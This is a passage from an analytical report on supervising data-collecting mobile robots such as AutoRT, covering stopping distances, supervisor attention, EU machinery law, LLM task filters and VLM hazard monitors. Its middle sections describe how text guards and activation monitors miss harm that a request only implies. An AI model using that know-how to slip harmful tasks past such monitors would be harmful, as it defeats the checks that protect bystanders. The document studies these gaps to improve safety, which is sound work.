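At 0.5 metres per second, the delay accounts for 86% of the stopping distance. Perfect brakes would save only 12.5 centimetres, whereas cutting the delay by half a second would save 25. Money is therefore likely to be better spent on moving the button closer to the supervisor's hand than on improving the brakes.

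The 1.5 seconds is an assumption that suits a supervisor who is already watching the right robot with a hand on the button. If the only button is on the robot and the supervisor stands 4 metres away, walking there adds nearly 3 seconds and increases the stopping distance to about 2.3 metres. The supervisor would also have to reach towards a misbehaving robot. Ahn and colleagues report that a physical button can disengage each robot immediately, but this does not count the time before somebody presses it.

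A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second without noticing it covers 2.8 metres in the 2 seconds the robot takes to stop. The robot also moves in that time, so the supervisor has to react while the two are still almost 3.7 metres apart. At that distance, an ordinary encounter in a corridor looks the same as the start of an accident, and a supervisor who pressed the button each time would get very little data. In practice, much of the safety in a shared corridor comes from people seeing the robot and stepping aside, as most do.

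A team can measure much of this budget. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to document how quickly a withdrawn authorisation reaches the part that moves. The team could also time the supervisor's response to harmless, unannounced surprises, such as a colleague rolling a ball into the robot's path. A few dozen trials would be more informative than any assumed reaction time.

### One supervisor and several robots

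AutoRT's supervisors each watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. With more than 20 robots running at the peak, that implies between four and seven supervisors. The rule required every robot to be within line of sight, but a supervisor with five robots in view may be watching only one of them closely.

If a supervisor watches five robots in turn for 2 seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for 8 seconds at a time. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second could travel 4 metres in that time, and nearly 5 before the supervisor could react and stop it. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of robots. Its last column gives the chance that a 3-second event, such as knocking over a glass, begins and ends while the robot is unwatched.

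| Robots per person | Unwatched stretch | Average wait for the next look | Chance of missing a 3-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 s | 1.3 s | 17% |
| 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 38% |
| 5 | 8 s | 3.2 s | 50% |
| 8 | 14 s | 6.1 s | 69% |

Real supervisors do better than this calculation suggests because they notice sudden movements at the edge of their vision, hear things fall, and watch a robot beside a person more closely than one in an empty corner. But the calculation also assumes that they never look at a phone or talk to a colleague, and that a supervisor who can see the robot can also see the hazard. A counter can hide a child from a supervisor who has a clear view of the robot's head.

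Having one person supervise eight stationary robots is easier to defend than the table suggests, because a stationary arm can't reach someone across the room, although it can still knock over a glass in front of it.

Teleoperation complicates supervision because the supervisors also steered the robots. When one person had three robots, Ahn and colleagues kept each episode's probability of teleoperation below one third. At exactly one third, with episodes of equal length, an average of one robot would need a driver at any moment, so the supervisor would be steering almost constantly and have almost no time to watch.

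The real share of teleoperated episodes was much lower, about 4% over the whole project. With three robots per person and equal episode lengths, a person would spend roughly 12% of the time steering. If a teleoperated episode took three times as long as an autonomous one, that would rise to about a third. The team wanted teleoperation to be at least as productive as one person working with one robot, and accepted that this could mean assisting the autonomous robots less often.

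The line-of-sight rule requires at least one person but doesn't bar that person from teleoperating one robot while supervising others. With several supervisors in a building, colleagues may have covered for one another. If they didn't, the rule gave little protection during teleoperation, since someone guiding a key into a lock can't also watch a robot behind them. A simple remedy is to pause the other robots whenever their supervisor takes the controls. At 12% of the time, this would be a modest loss of data that seems well worth accepting in a building full of people.

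### What attention research suggests

The calculation about glances assumes that supervisors recognise a hazard whenever they look at one, but several decades of experiments on people monitoring machines give reason to doubt this.

Norman Mackworth began this line of research for Britain's Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps, one per second. Every few minutes it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. The decline came within the first hour, which suggests that changing supervisors once or twice a day wouldn't prevent it.

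Rare events are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Dangerous moments in AutoRT were probably much rarer than one in a hundred episodes. The scripted policy also failed in 79% of its attempts, or about 58,000 times, so supervisors regularly saw robots make odd but harmless movements, and a dangerous one would have looked much like them.

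The evidence most relevant to teleoperation comes from a flight simulation. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people two tasks to do by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and asked them to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about 82% of its misses when its reliability varied over time, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant, apparently because they had learned to leave the gauges to it. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the system performed well. Steering one robot while being responsible for four others is close to the condition in which people did badly.

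People can also trust a robot they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. A trained supervisor who often sees robots fail may well trust them less than these members of the public did under stress. The study is more worrying for offices and homes, where bystanders must decide for themselves whether to keep clear.

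None of these experiments involved supervising mobile manipulators. Mackworth's participants sat alone in front of a dial, while AutoRT's supervisors moved around, tidied up and did several kinds of work, which probably kept them more alert. But tidying up also took their eyes off the robots. The direction of these effects is well established, but their size in an office full of robots is unknown.

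Researchers have also tried to work out how many robots one person can manage. A common measure is fan-out, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) set out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can handle four robots. This number, called the fan-out, measures productivity. For safety, the relevant neglect time is how soon something serious could happen after the supervisor looks away. If that is 2 seconds and each look takes 2 seconds, the fan-out is only two. AutoRT's three to five robots per person could therefore be a sensible number for keeping robots busy but too many for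 preventing accidents.

One person can supervise many more machines when the machines rarely need urgent help. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel who redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance fell significantly at 16, and it tended to suffer once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. The missiles flew themselves and the software displayed what needed a decision, whereas AutoRT's supervisors had to notice problems themselves. Judging whether supervision is adequate therefore requires knowing whether the robots can alert a supervisor before a situation becomes urgent, as well as how many robots there are.

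### Supervising from another room

Teams that want more robots per supervisor are moving the supervisor away from the robot. *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example for small factories. The robot plans a movement and shows the remote operator a simulation of it and an estimate of how uncertain its map is. The operator can approve the plan, suggest changes or take over by teleoperation. The operator then watches the movement and stops the robot if a collision looks likely. The aim is for one person to support several robots around a building.

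Approving a plan in advance has a big advantage over reacting to a movement, because the operator has time to decide before the robot moves. But operators of the first prototype found it hard to judge from the screen whether a driving plan was safe. A camera fixed to the base gave them a poor sense of the surroundings, the planned routes passed very close to obstacles, and the robot didn't avoid people or chairs that were missing from its map. The engineers improved remote supervision in the second version by adding cameras and a laser scanner, and by making the robot avoid moving obstacles automatically, so that operators had fewer hazards to spot.

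The operator's screen in that system includes an emergency stop button, which can work only if the operator's computer and the network connection are working. The operator is also reacting to slightly delayed video. At 0.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 15 centimetres to the distance the robot travels before stopping.

Home robots raise the same problems with fewer people around. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. A remote worker can decline a bad task and let go of the controls, but can't pick a toy off the stove or lift the robot off someone. The only person near enough to press a physical button might be a child or a sleeping resident. This makes automatic protection more important in a home than in AutoRT's offices, where a trained adult was in the room.

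Most of the newer robot-learning systems covered earlier use stationary arms, so they offer no better ratio for mobile robots in shared buildings. AutoRT's three to five robots per person remains the main published figure for this kind of work. Ahn and colleagues present it as evidence that robot deployment can grow faster than the number of employees, but they didn't test whether it was safe.

### Slow robots and automatic person detection

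All of this matters more because people are the first line of defence. Brad Porter, who runs the robotics company Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint republished, that the risks need to be kept in perspective because his wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. But walking speed is too fast for a supervisor to be much help in a corridor. At 0.25 metres per second, even a delay of 1.5 seconds gives a stopping distance of only 41 centimetres, and many bystanders could step aside. Data collection has no customers waiting, so a team can drive its robots slowly more easily than a warehouse can.

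Sensors can also monitor the robot. Frese, Zube and Frey (2020), in *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation*, built a mobile manipulator that measures its distance from everything around it and slows down or stops when something comes close. It also tracks moving objects and predicts their positions so that it can react before they arrive. If such a system responds in 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second stops within 23 centimetres instead of 88. The system also monitors one robot continuously, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in a person.

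The difficulty is what the sensors can't see. If an arm or a box blocks the view, a person behind it may be much closer than the nearest visible point. Frese and colleagues deal with this by treating hidden space as occupied unless another sensor can see that it is empty. For sensor i, let V_i be the space in its field of view, O_i the part that obstacles fill or hide, and R_i the part that the robot itself fills or hides. The space the sensor can vouch for is

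F_i = V_i \ (O_i ∪ R_i)

that is, everything in view except O_i and R_i. The software then subtracts from each O_i whatever the other sensors have found to be empty, and keeps the robot away from the rest. This is a cautious rule, and it costs some freedom of movement in a cluttered room.

The software also needs an exception to obstacle avoidance for any object the robot has to grasp, because the robot can't pick up a sponge while keeping its distance from it. If the robot mistakes a hand for the sponge, the exception would apply to the hand. The next protection would be the force-triggered pause, followed by the supervisor.

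Sensors in the building can fill some of the gaps. In June 2026, FORT Robotics and the chip company Nvidia announced a system that uses workplace cameras to extend what a robot can perceive and adjust its behaviour, according to The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026). The companies say it will be possible to certify the system for safety, and FORT still sells line-of-sight and remote human control alongside it. The vendors have published no error rates to support their claims, but a ceiling camera could plausibly see the child behind the counter whom both the robot and the supervisor would miss.

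A distance sensor cannot detect that a stove is hot, and a vision-language model that can halt a robot near people is still too unreliable to be the only protection. It makes sense to let automatic systems prevent collisions, which happen too fast for people to stop, and to have people watch for slower, more unusual hazards. A supervisor who doesn't have to worry about collisions can check each robot less often and think harder about what it is doing. But the automatic systems would need to work extremely well, because the 1993 flight simulation suggests that people soon stop checking a system that seems dependable.

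### What European law will require of a supervisor

Europe's machinery rules are moving towards a similar division. The old directive was based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, according to an EU paper published by the Austrian Parliament. A new regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. The new regulation recognises autonomous mobile machinery as a separate category and defines a supervisor as the person responsible for overseeing such machinery.

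The European Union describes the supervisory function as remote and "non permanent" surveillance, so it doesn't expect the supervisor to watch all the time. Where the function is relevant to a machine, the requirements are fairly specific:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that call for intervention, including ones that are about to happen.
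- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- Those commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and while the protective devices are operational.
- The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is inactive.

Most importantly, the control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving commands. The machine must also work inside an enclosed zone, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. AutoRT's published guardrails for open offices include neither an enclosed zone nor such devices, since the driving boundary is set in software rather than by a physical guard, and the force sensors detect people only on contact.

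Under AutoRT's way of working, a person who alternates between watching five robots and steering one would also keep switching legal roles. The regulation would treat them as a supervisor while they watch and as a driver while they steer by remote control, and a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, but it calls for designs that avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration," which is hard to reconcile with looking from robot to robot for a whole shift.

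It is less certain that the regulation would cover such a project. It exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but seven months in offices, kitchens and cafeterias doesn't fit that description well. An organisation that builds a robot for its own use still counts as a manufacturer. A laboratory could argue that an office full of researchers is its laboratory, though that argument is probably weaker for a cafeteria. The regulation also excludes household appliances that other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment already cover, so it may not apply to some home robots.

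The requirements may still grow. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the machinery regulation. EUROGIP lists human monitoring among the subjects of those rules and notes that their practical effect will depend on the Commission's text. Until then, a manufacturer whose robot uses AI to detect people must meet the regulation's general safety requirements, but there is no harmonised standard under that regulation that explains how.

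## Do clearing the room and screening tasks catch the remaining hazards?

A supervisor who can't react in time to a moving robot can still prevent some accidents before the robot starts moving. AutoRT's staff took dangerous objects out of the rooms, and its prompts included an instruction for the LLM not to propose tasks involving such objects.

Clearing the room and screening tasks caught many hazards that a force limit or a stop button would miss, but not all of them. In the paper's test, about one in fifteen tasks that passed the filter was unsuitable. Both precautions also treat objects one at a time, so they can miss accidents that come from combining two harmless objects, such as a full cup and a laptop. The best recent models recognise many of these combinations, but tests in 2026 still found models weak at noticing harm that an instruction only implies and at warning of danger when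 the warning would be useful.

### Why AutoRT did both

Ahn and colleagues concede that prompting doesn't guarantee safety. But if staff have removed a knife from the room, the robot can't pick it up, whatever the LLM proposes.

Clearing the room also prevents accidents during permitted tasks. For example, a robot reaching for a sponge may knock a knife off the counter. The prompt covers things that staff can't remove, such as people and fridges, and anything they overlooked.

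### What the robot constitution says

The constitution has nine short rules in four groups:

- **Foundational rules.** A robot may not injure a human being. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the rule against injury. It must obey people, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.
- **Safety rules.** The robot must not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or other living things. It must not touch sharp objects, such as knives, or electrical ones, such as computers.
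- **Embodiment rules.** It must not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms.
- **Guidance rule.** It should follow the human command, if there is one.

The foundational rules adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, with two changes. Ahn and colleagues dropped the first law's clause against letting someone come to harm through inaction, because their robots can do so little and because they didn't want to bias them towards inaction. The second reason is puzzling, since the clause would push a robot to step in. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, reversing Asimov's order, because they thought people were more likely to endanger these robots with a bad request than the robots were to need stricter obedience.

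The rules protect people and the robot, but no general rule protects other people's property. According to the paper, the safety rules discourage handling fragile objects, but the printed prompt contains no such rule, and one of the sample tasks is to pick up a glass and put it down again. The rules also don't cover heat, liquids or cleaning chemicals, so the LLM has to infer those dangers from the general rule against injury.

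The prompt's worked examples also contradict its rules. They approve watering a plant, which is a living thing, and putting beans into a coffee grinder, which is usually electrical. LLMs tend to imitate the examples in their prompts, so these two may lead the filter to apply the rules loosely. When the team asked for gardening tasks, the LLM suggested removing dead leaves from a plant. That is hardly dangerous, but a rule that a sensible reader would sometimes ignore is a poor basis for automatic screening.

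### The test in ordinary rooms

Ahn and colleagues hand-labelled the 259 tasks that the LLM had proposed for 64 scenes. They counted a task as acceptable only if it was both safe and feasible.

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable tasks | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter rejected more good tasks than bad ones, but this matters little here because the robot needs only one task from each list, and Ahn and colleagues say they would rather reject too much than too little. The more serious problem is that the filter missed 14 of the 31 unsuitable tasks. Its recall, the share of unsuitable tasks it rejected, was 55%, but with so few tasks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. Some of the missed tasks may have been infeasible rather than unsafe.

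The operators rejected all 14 tasks when they came up for teleoperation. This human check covered only about 4% of episodes, but every known miss occurred in that kind of episode. The check added almost no work because the operator had to read the task anyway.

This is only mildly reassuring about the other 96%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 214 accepted tasks were meant for the scripted policy or RT-2. If it was 100, finding no bad tasks among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% (the usual 95% bound is 3/n), or about 2,200 of the 74,229 autonomous episodes. Most of those would probably be harmless failures, because the scripted policy could only pick things up. But nobody reviewed those tasks individually before the robot attempted them.

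### The test in rooms set up to be dangerous

For a harder test, the team arranged five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They generated tasks with three prompts. One included the constitution, one omitted it, and the third omitted it and asked for harmful tasks. They then compared two filters, one with the constitution and one without.

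| | Prompt asking for harm | Prompt without rules | Prompt with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks, no filter | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Safe tasks, filter without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Safe tasks, filter with constitution | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Recall, filter without rules | 11% | 29% | 13% |
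| Recall, filter with constitution | 94% | 85% | 67% |

The paper gives the last recall figure as 26 out of 39, which seems to be copied from another cell. The other counts imply 10 out of 15, which is also 67%.

The constitution clearly helps. Without it, an LLM asked for creative, dexterous movements in a room containing knives proposed unsafe tasks 82% of the time, although nobody had requested anything harmful. The text of the rules also matters more than the worked examples. The filter that kept the examples but not the rules caught at most 29% of the unsafe tasks, even though some of the examples cite the rules by number.

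However, the filter's recall falls from 94% to 67% as the proposals improve. This makes sense because both LLM calls use the same rules. The unsafe tasks that remain after the first call are mostly ones whose danger the LLM failed to recognise, and the second call often misses it too. The 55% from ordinary rooms fits this pattern, although that test also counted infeasible tasks. A team that tested its filter only on blatantly harmful tasks would be far too confident in it.

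Even with the constitution in both prompts, 5 of the 30 surviving tasks (one in six) were unsafe. In the ordinary rooms, one in fifteen tasks was unsuitable, a broader category than unsafe. The samples are too small and too different for a precise comparison, but they support the decision to clear the rooms instead of relying on the prompts.

### Why a cleared room doesn't stay clear

Somebody who slices an apple in a shared kitchen and leaves the knife on the counter undoes the morning's clearing. If one dangerous object appears every two hours and stays until staff next clear the room, then clearing every eight hours means the room contains two such objects on average. Clearing every two hours would reduce the average to a half, but would take four times as many rounds. Ahn and colleagues don't report how often their staff cleared the room.

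Homes are even harder to clear. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists misplaced objects, pets, children, hot surfaces and cleaning chemicals among their hazards, and notes that furniture moves around. A family can't remove the stove before the robot starts. Clearing also limits the training data, since a policy trained only in cleared rooms gets no practice at working safely near a knife.

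The prompt is supposed to catch hazards that staff miss, but it can't catch a knife that the VLM's description leaves out. Vague descriptions cause a similar problem. One of AutoRT's sample tasks was to pick up "the blue and yellow object", and a filter that reads only text can't tell whether that object is sharp, electrical or a toy. Objects that the VLM invents are usually less dangerous because the gripper will probably close on air, but it may close on whatever is really there.

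The team also brought in 100 or more toys, cans and other items for variety. Staff could easily check 100 items one at a time, but an item that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with another, such as a soda can in a microwave, which is a fire risk. One hundred items form 4,950 pairs, before counting the laptops, stoves and microwaves already in the building.

### Harmless objects in harmful combinations

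AutoRT's rules concern single objects or the robot's own limits, and none covers interactions between objects. For example, the electrical rule forbids handling a laptop but not carrying coffee over one.

Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, built a system for such cases. It works in four steps:

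1. A VLM receives one image of the scene and the instruction. If the task can't be done safely at all, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, the VLM rejects it.
2. Otherwise, the VLM names pairs of objects and a spatial relation to avoid, for example that the cup must not pass above the laptop. It does this by calling predefined functions instead of writing free text.
3. Other software finds the objects in the image and uses depth data to place them in space. For "not above the laptop", it extends the laptop's shape upwards into a pillar.
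4. A conventional obstacle-avoidance program steers the held object around the pillar.

The last step needs a smooth measure of how close the cup is to the pillar, so the software blurs the points that make up the pillar into a density ρ and calculates

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

ρ_ref is the density at the pillar's surface, and κ sets how far the pillar's influence reaches. Γ is 1 on the surface, lower inside and higher outside. The program evaluates Γ at the corners, face centres and centre of a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, so the cup's rim can't pass over the keyboard even when the gripper is clear of it.

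The system rejected all 96 tasks that it should have rejected and none of the 183 that it shouldn't have. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the 96 were only three tasks repeated with variations, and every version of the system rejected them all, including one that saw only the instruction. The second result is more impressive because other versions wrongly rejected many of the 183 tasks. The version that used the same functions but read a text description, as AutoRT's LLM does, rejected 54 (30%), and the VLM with the image but without the functions rejected 127 (69%).

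In simulation, the robot completed 81.4% of tasks without entering a hazardous region, compared with 51.7% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. These averages include scenes with no hazard. In the three scenes with an avoidable hazard, the system was less reliable, but its advantage over obstacle avoidance was much larger. It succeeded safely in 80%, 60% and 58% of runs, against 0%, 10% and 0% for obstacle avoidance. In each of these scenes, the robot finished between 10% and 20% of its runs after passing through the region it was supposed to avoid. On a real arm, it succeeded safely in nine of ten runs across two scenes.

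Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also compared seven VLMs, with a plain prompt and with their functions:

| Model | Hazards missed, plain prompt | Hazards missed, functions | Tasks wrongly rejected, plain prompt | Tasks wrongly rejected, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 25.6% | 9.3% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
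| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

The functions made GPT-4o usable. Without them, this older model rejected nearly everything. The team used it for the main experiments because it was cheap. But four of the other models, including Google DeepMind's robotics model, missed more hazards with the functions than without them. GPT-6 with a plain prompt missed only 2.5% of hazards and wrongly rejected nothing. It cost about four times as much as GPT-4o, which is probably worth it for a robot that attempts a few dozen tasks a day.

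These figures come from a few tabletop scenes whose hazards the researchers chose themselves. The system checks the scene only once, before the arm moves, and its vocabulary covers only the positions of objects relative to each other. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave hazards that grow with time or depend on earlier actions to future work.

### Harm that an instruction only implies

The camera image shows both the cup and the laptop, but some dangers depend on facts that no camera shows, such as who will use the room next. For example, moving a box into a corridor is harmless unless a blind colleague walks there every morning.

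Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether text guards, models that flag requests that look harmful, detect this kind of context. They took five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and added reasons that made each task harmful without changing the task itself. Each reason came in three versions, which implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it outright, along with a harmless control of similar length.

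The robot policy, a VLA called π0.5, completed between 95% and 97% of runs in every condition. It can't refuse, and the stated purpose made no difference to its movements. The guards noticed the purpose only when the wording was blunt:

| Share flagged as harmful | Implied | Stated as fact | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 2% | 94% |
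| Human annotators | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The human figures show that the implied harm wasn't especially obscure, though the annotators also saw harm in 10% of the controls.

The guards were built for chat, which may make the comparison unfair, so Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. When a guard was allowed to flag one or two of the 71, between 50% and 90% of the runs with implied harm still ended with the task done and no flag raised. When it was allowed to flag seven, or about 10%, the range fell to 13–62%.

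A false-alarm rate of 10% would annoy the owner of a household robot, but it matters much less in data collection, because the LLM proposes several tasks and the robot attempts only one. AutoRT's filter rejected 12% of the acceptable tasks without much harm to the project. Teams that collect data should therefore use much stricter filters than a household product could, as long as those filters don't mainly reject the unfamiliar tasks the teams want most.

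Karne and Balaji also tried monitoring the policy's internal activations instead of its instructions. In the models the VLAs were built from, a simple classifier using these activations separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. The separation was weaker after robot training, and in π0.5 the classifier flagged only 12% to 16% of the harmful instructions. Its success in the original models may have depended partly on vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well.

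The study covers malicious requests from people in one simulated kitchen, whereas AutoRT's tasks came from an LLM and were not meant to cause harm. The study is still relevant to AutoRT because the LLM's proposals are short and neutrally worded, so a filter that reacts mainly to alarming words will find few of them.

### Can a model warn of danger while the robot moves?

Screening before a task can't catch a hazard that develops during it, so several groups have tested VLMs as continuous monitors. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos of household robots doing something unsafe, made using simulation and generated video and based partly on American hospital records of injuries. For each video, people marked when the danger first became visible and when it became unavoidable. A monitor gets full marks only if it raises the alarm after the danger becomes visible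 and at least 0.2 seconds before it becomes unavoidable. The VLMs often missed the critical object, timed their warnings badly and struggled to reason about cause and effect.

Pu and colleagues propose pairing a small, fast model with a large, slow one. The small model labels each frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot at once, and yellow triggers the large model while the small one keeps monitoring. The division of labour is sensible, but the small model checks only one frame per second during green periods. *TSHA* (2026) tested 22 VLMs on indoor scenes with several hazards at once, such as a child left alone near a dangerous object, and also found substantial inadequacies.

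The worst results come from *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three open VLMs on classifying 34,912 recorded frames from robots driving among people and obstacles as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 71.6% for answering "safe" every time. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, even when the model also received the measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

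The models did better at sensing trouble in advance. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and the best configurations gave some warning before 84 of them. To judge whether a warning was useful, Farooq and colleagues calculated the time a robot needs:

T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin

A warning counted as well timed if it left at least this long, but no more than a few seconds longer. Even with 5 extra seconds allowed, the best configuration gave a well-timed warning for only 19 of the 86 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11 and not at all for 7.

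A warning that comes too early is better than none, since the robot can slow down. But a model that warns most of the time will warn before nearly every accident, and one of the two configurations that covered 84 events was right about only 54% of frames. A robot that slowed down for all of that configuration's warnings would move very slowly overall.

This result doesn't rule out VLMs as monitors, because the three tested were all small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and untrained for the task. The labels were also based mainly on distance or contact, which a laser scanner or a bumper can measure directly. A VLM is more useful for recognising that a stove is hot or a cup is full, which this study didn't test.

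### Could a person check every task?

The operators' check caught all 14 of the filter's known misses, and human annotators recognised most of the implied harm that the guards let through. Extending the operators' check to the autonomous episodes would have taken little time. AutoRT averaged roughly 370 episodes a day across the whole fleet. If a person needed five seconds to read each task and look at a photo of the scene, checking all of them would take about half an hour a day. The photo matters because it might let the person spot the knife or the laptop that the VLM's description left out.

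The attention problem would return in a milder form, because someone who approves hundreds of harmless tasks in a row will start to approve them without reading them. A team could measure this by occasionally including a task known to be bad and counting how many of these are approved. Screening also can't prevent the sponge task that ends with a knife on the floor, so staff would still have to clear the room.

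This arrangement wouldn't scale indefinitely, because a fleet recording fifty times as many episodes would need about 26 hours of checking a day, or more than three people working full time. By then the team would have many human verdicts, and it could have people check only tasks that are new to a particular room and use the filter for the rest.

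## What has to be verified as robots and language models improve?

A fleet large enough to overwhelm human checkers would probably also have better robots and better models than AutoRT did. Ahn and colleagues expected such progress to make verification harder because people would demand more of robots. Greater skill would also make verification harder, since AutoRT's robots were safe partly because they were bad at their tasks.

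Engineers have a mature method for verifying a stop circuit but no comparable method for verifying a model's judgement. A period without accidents is a poor substitute unless it is far longer than AutoRT's.

### What improvement does to the risk

Better models clearly help. In the tabletop tests by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, GPT-6 missed 2.5% of the hazards, whereas AutoRT's filter missed 45% of the unsuitable tasks in ordinary rooms. Differences between the tests are unlikely to fully explain so large a gap.

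RT-2 succeeded in 4.7% of its AutoRT episodes. More recently, an agent on a real mobile robot succeeded 38% of the time when it first had to find the object, and the vision-language-action model π0.5 completed at least 95% of its runs in one simulated kitchen. In 2025, its developer, Physical Intelligence, also showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The improvement is large, but it is hard to express as one number because none of these later tests repeats AutoRT's conditions.

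A simple model shows why success can cut both ways. Let s be the policy's success rate, b the share of attempted tasks that would do harm if the robot completed them, and c the chance that a failed attempt does harm. The harm per episode is then

H = bs + c(1 − s)

The harm rate H rises with the success rate s when the share of attempted tasks that are harmful (b) is greater than the share of failures that break something (c), and falls when b is smaller. Suppose c is 1%. If b is 0.2%, raising the success rate from 5% to 70% lowers H from 0.96% of episodes to 0.44%. If b is 2%, the same improvement raises H from 1.05% to 1.7%. A better policy therefore makes the fleet safer only if the task filter already keeps b below c.

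RT-2 completed only 4.7% of its tasks, so many of the bad tasks that the filter missed were never carried out. Raising the success rate to the 71.9% that Fang and colleagues reached in a familiar workspace would multiply the number of completed tasks by about 15. To keep the number of completed bad tasks constant, the filter would have to miss about 3% of bad tasks instead of 45%. GPT-6 missed 2.5%, which suggests that the best models might narrowly meet that target, provided that the result carries over from a few tabletops to whole offices and the fleet doesn't attempt more tasks.

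Several of AutoRT's other guardrails depended on what the robots couldn't do:

- Ahn and colleagues describe the constitution's safety rules as "based on current capabilities in deployment." One embodiment rule tells the LLM that the robot can't open a bottle because it has only one arm. A two-armed robot can open a bottle, which may contain drain cleaner, and no rule mentions chemicals.
- A script that could only pick things up ran 95% of the episodes, so a supervisor usually knew what a robot was about to do. A VLA that follows thousands of instructions is harder to predict.
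- People read the most unusual tasks before attempting them, because those tasks went to teleoperation. Ahn and colleagues want more robust and diverse autonomous policies. If such a policy took over the unusual tasks, nobody would read them unless the team added a new check.

Speed and weight also matter. A robot driving twice as fast hits with twice the initial force and needs more than twice the distance to stop. When robots perform well, managers also have a reason to assign more of them to each supervisor, who then has less time to notice these hazards.

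### How engineers verify a stop

Verification starts with a specification precise enough to test, such as "if the external torque on any joint exceeds 20 N·m, the arm stops within 100 milliseconds and stays stopped until a person resets it." "The robot pauses if the force is too high" is too vague.

The engineer then decides how reliable the function has to be. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five performance levels by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, even if no one gets hurt.

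| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in continuous use |
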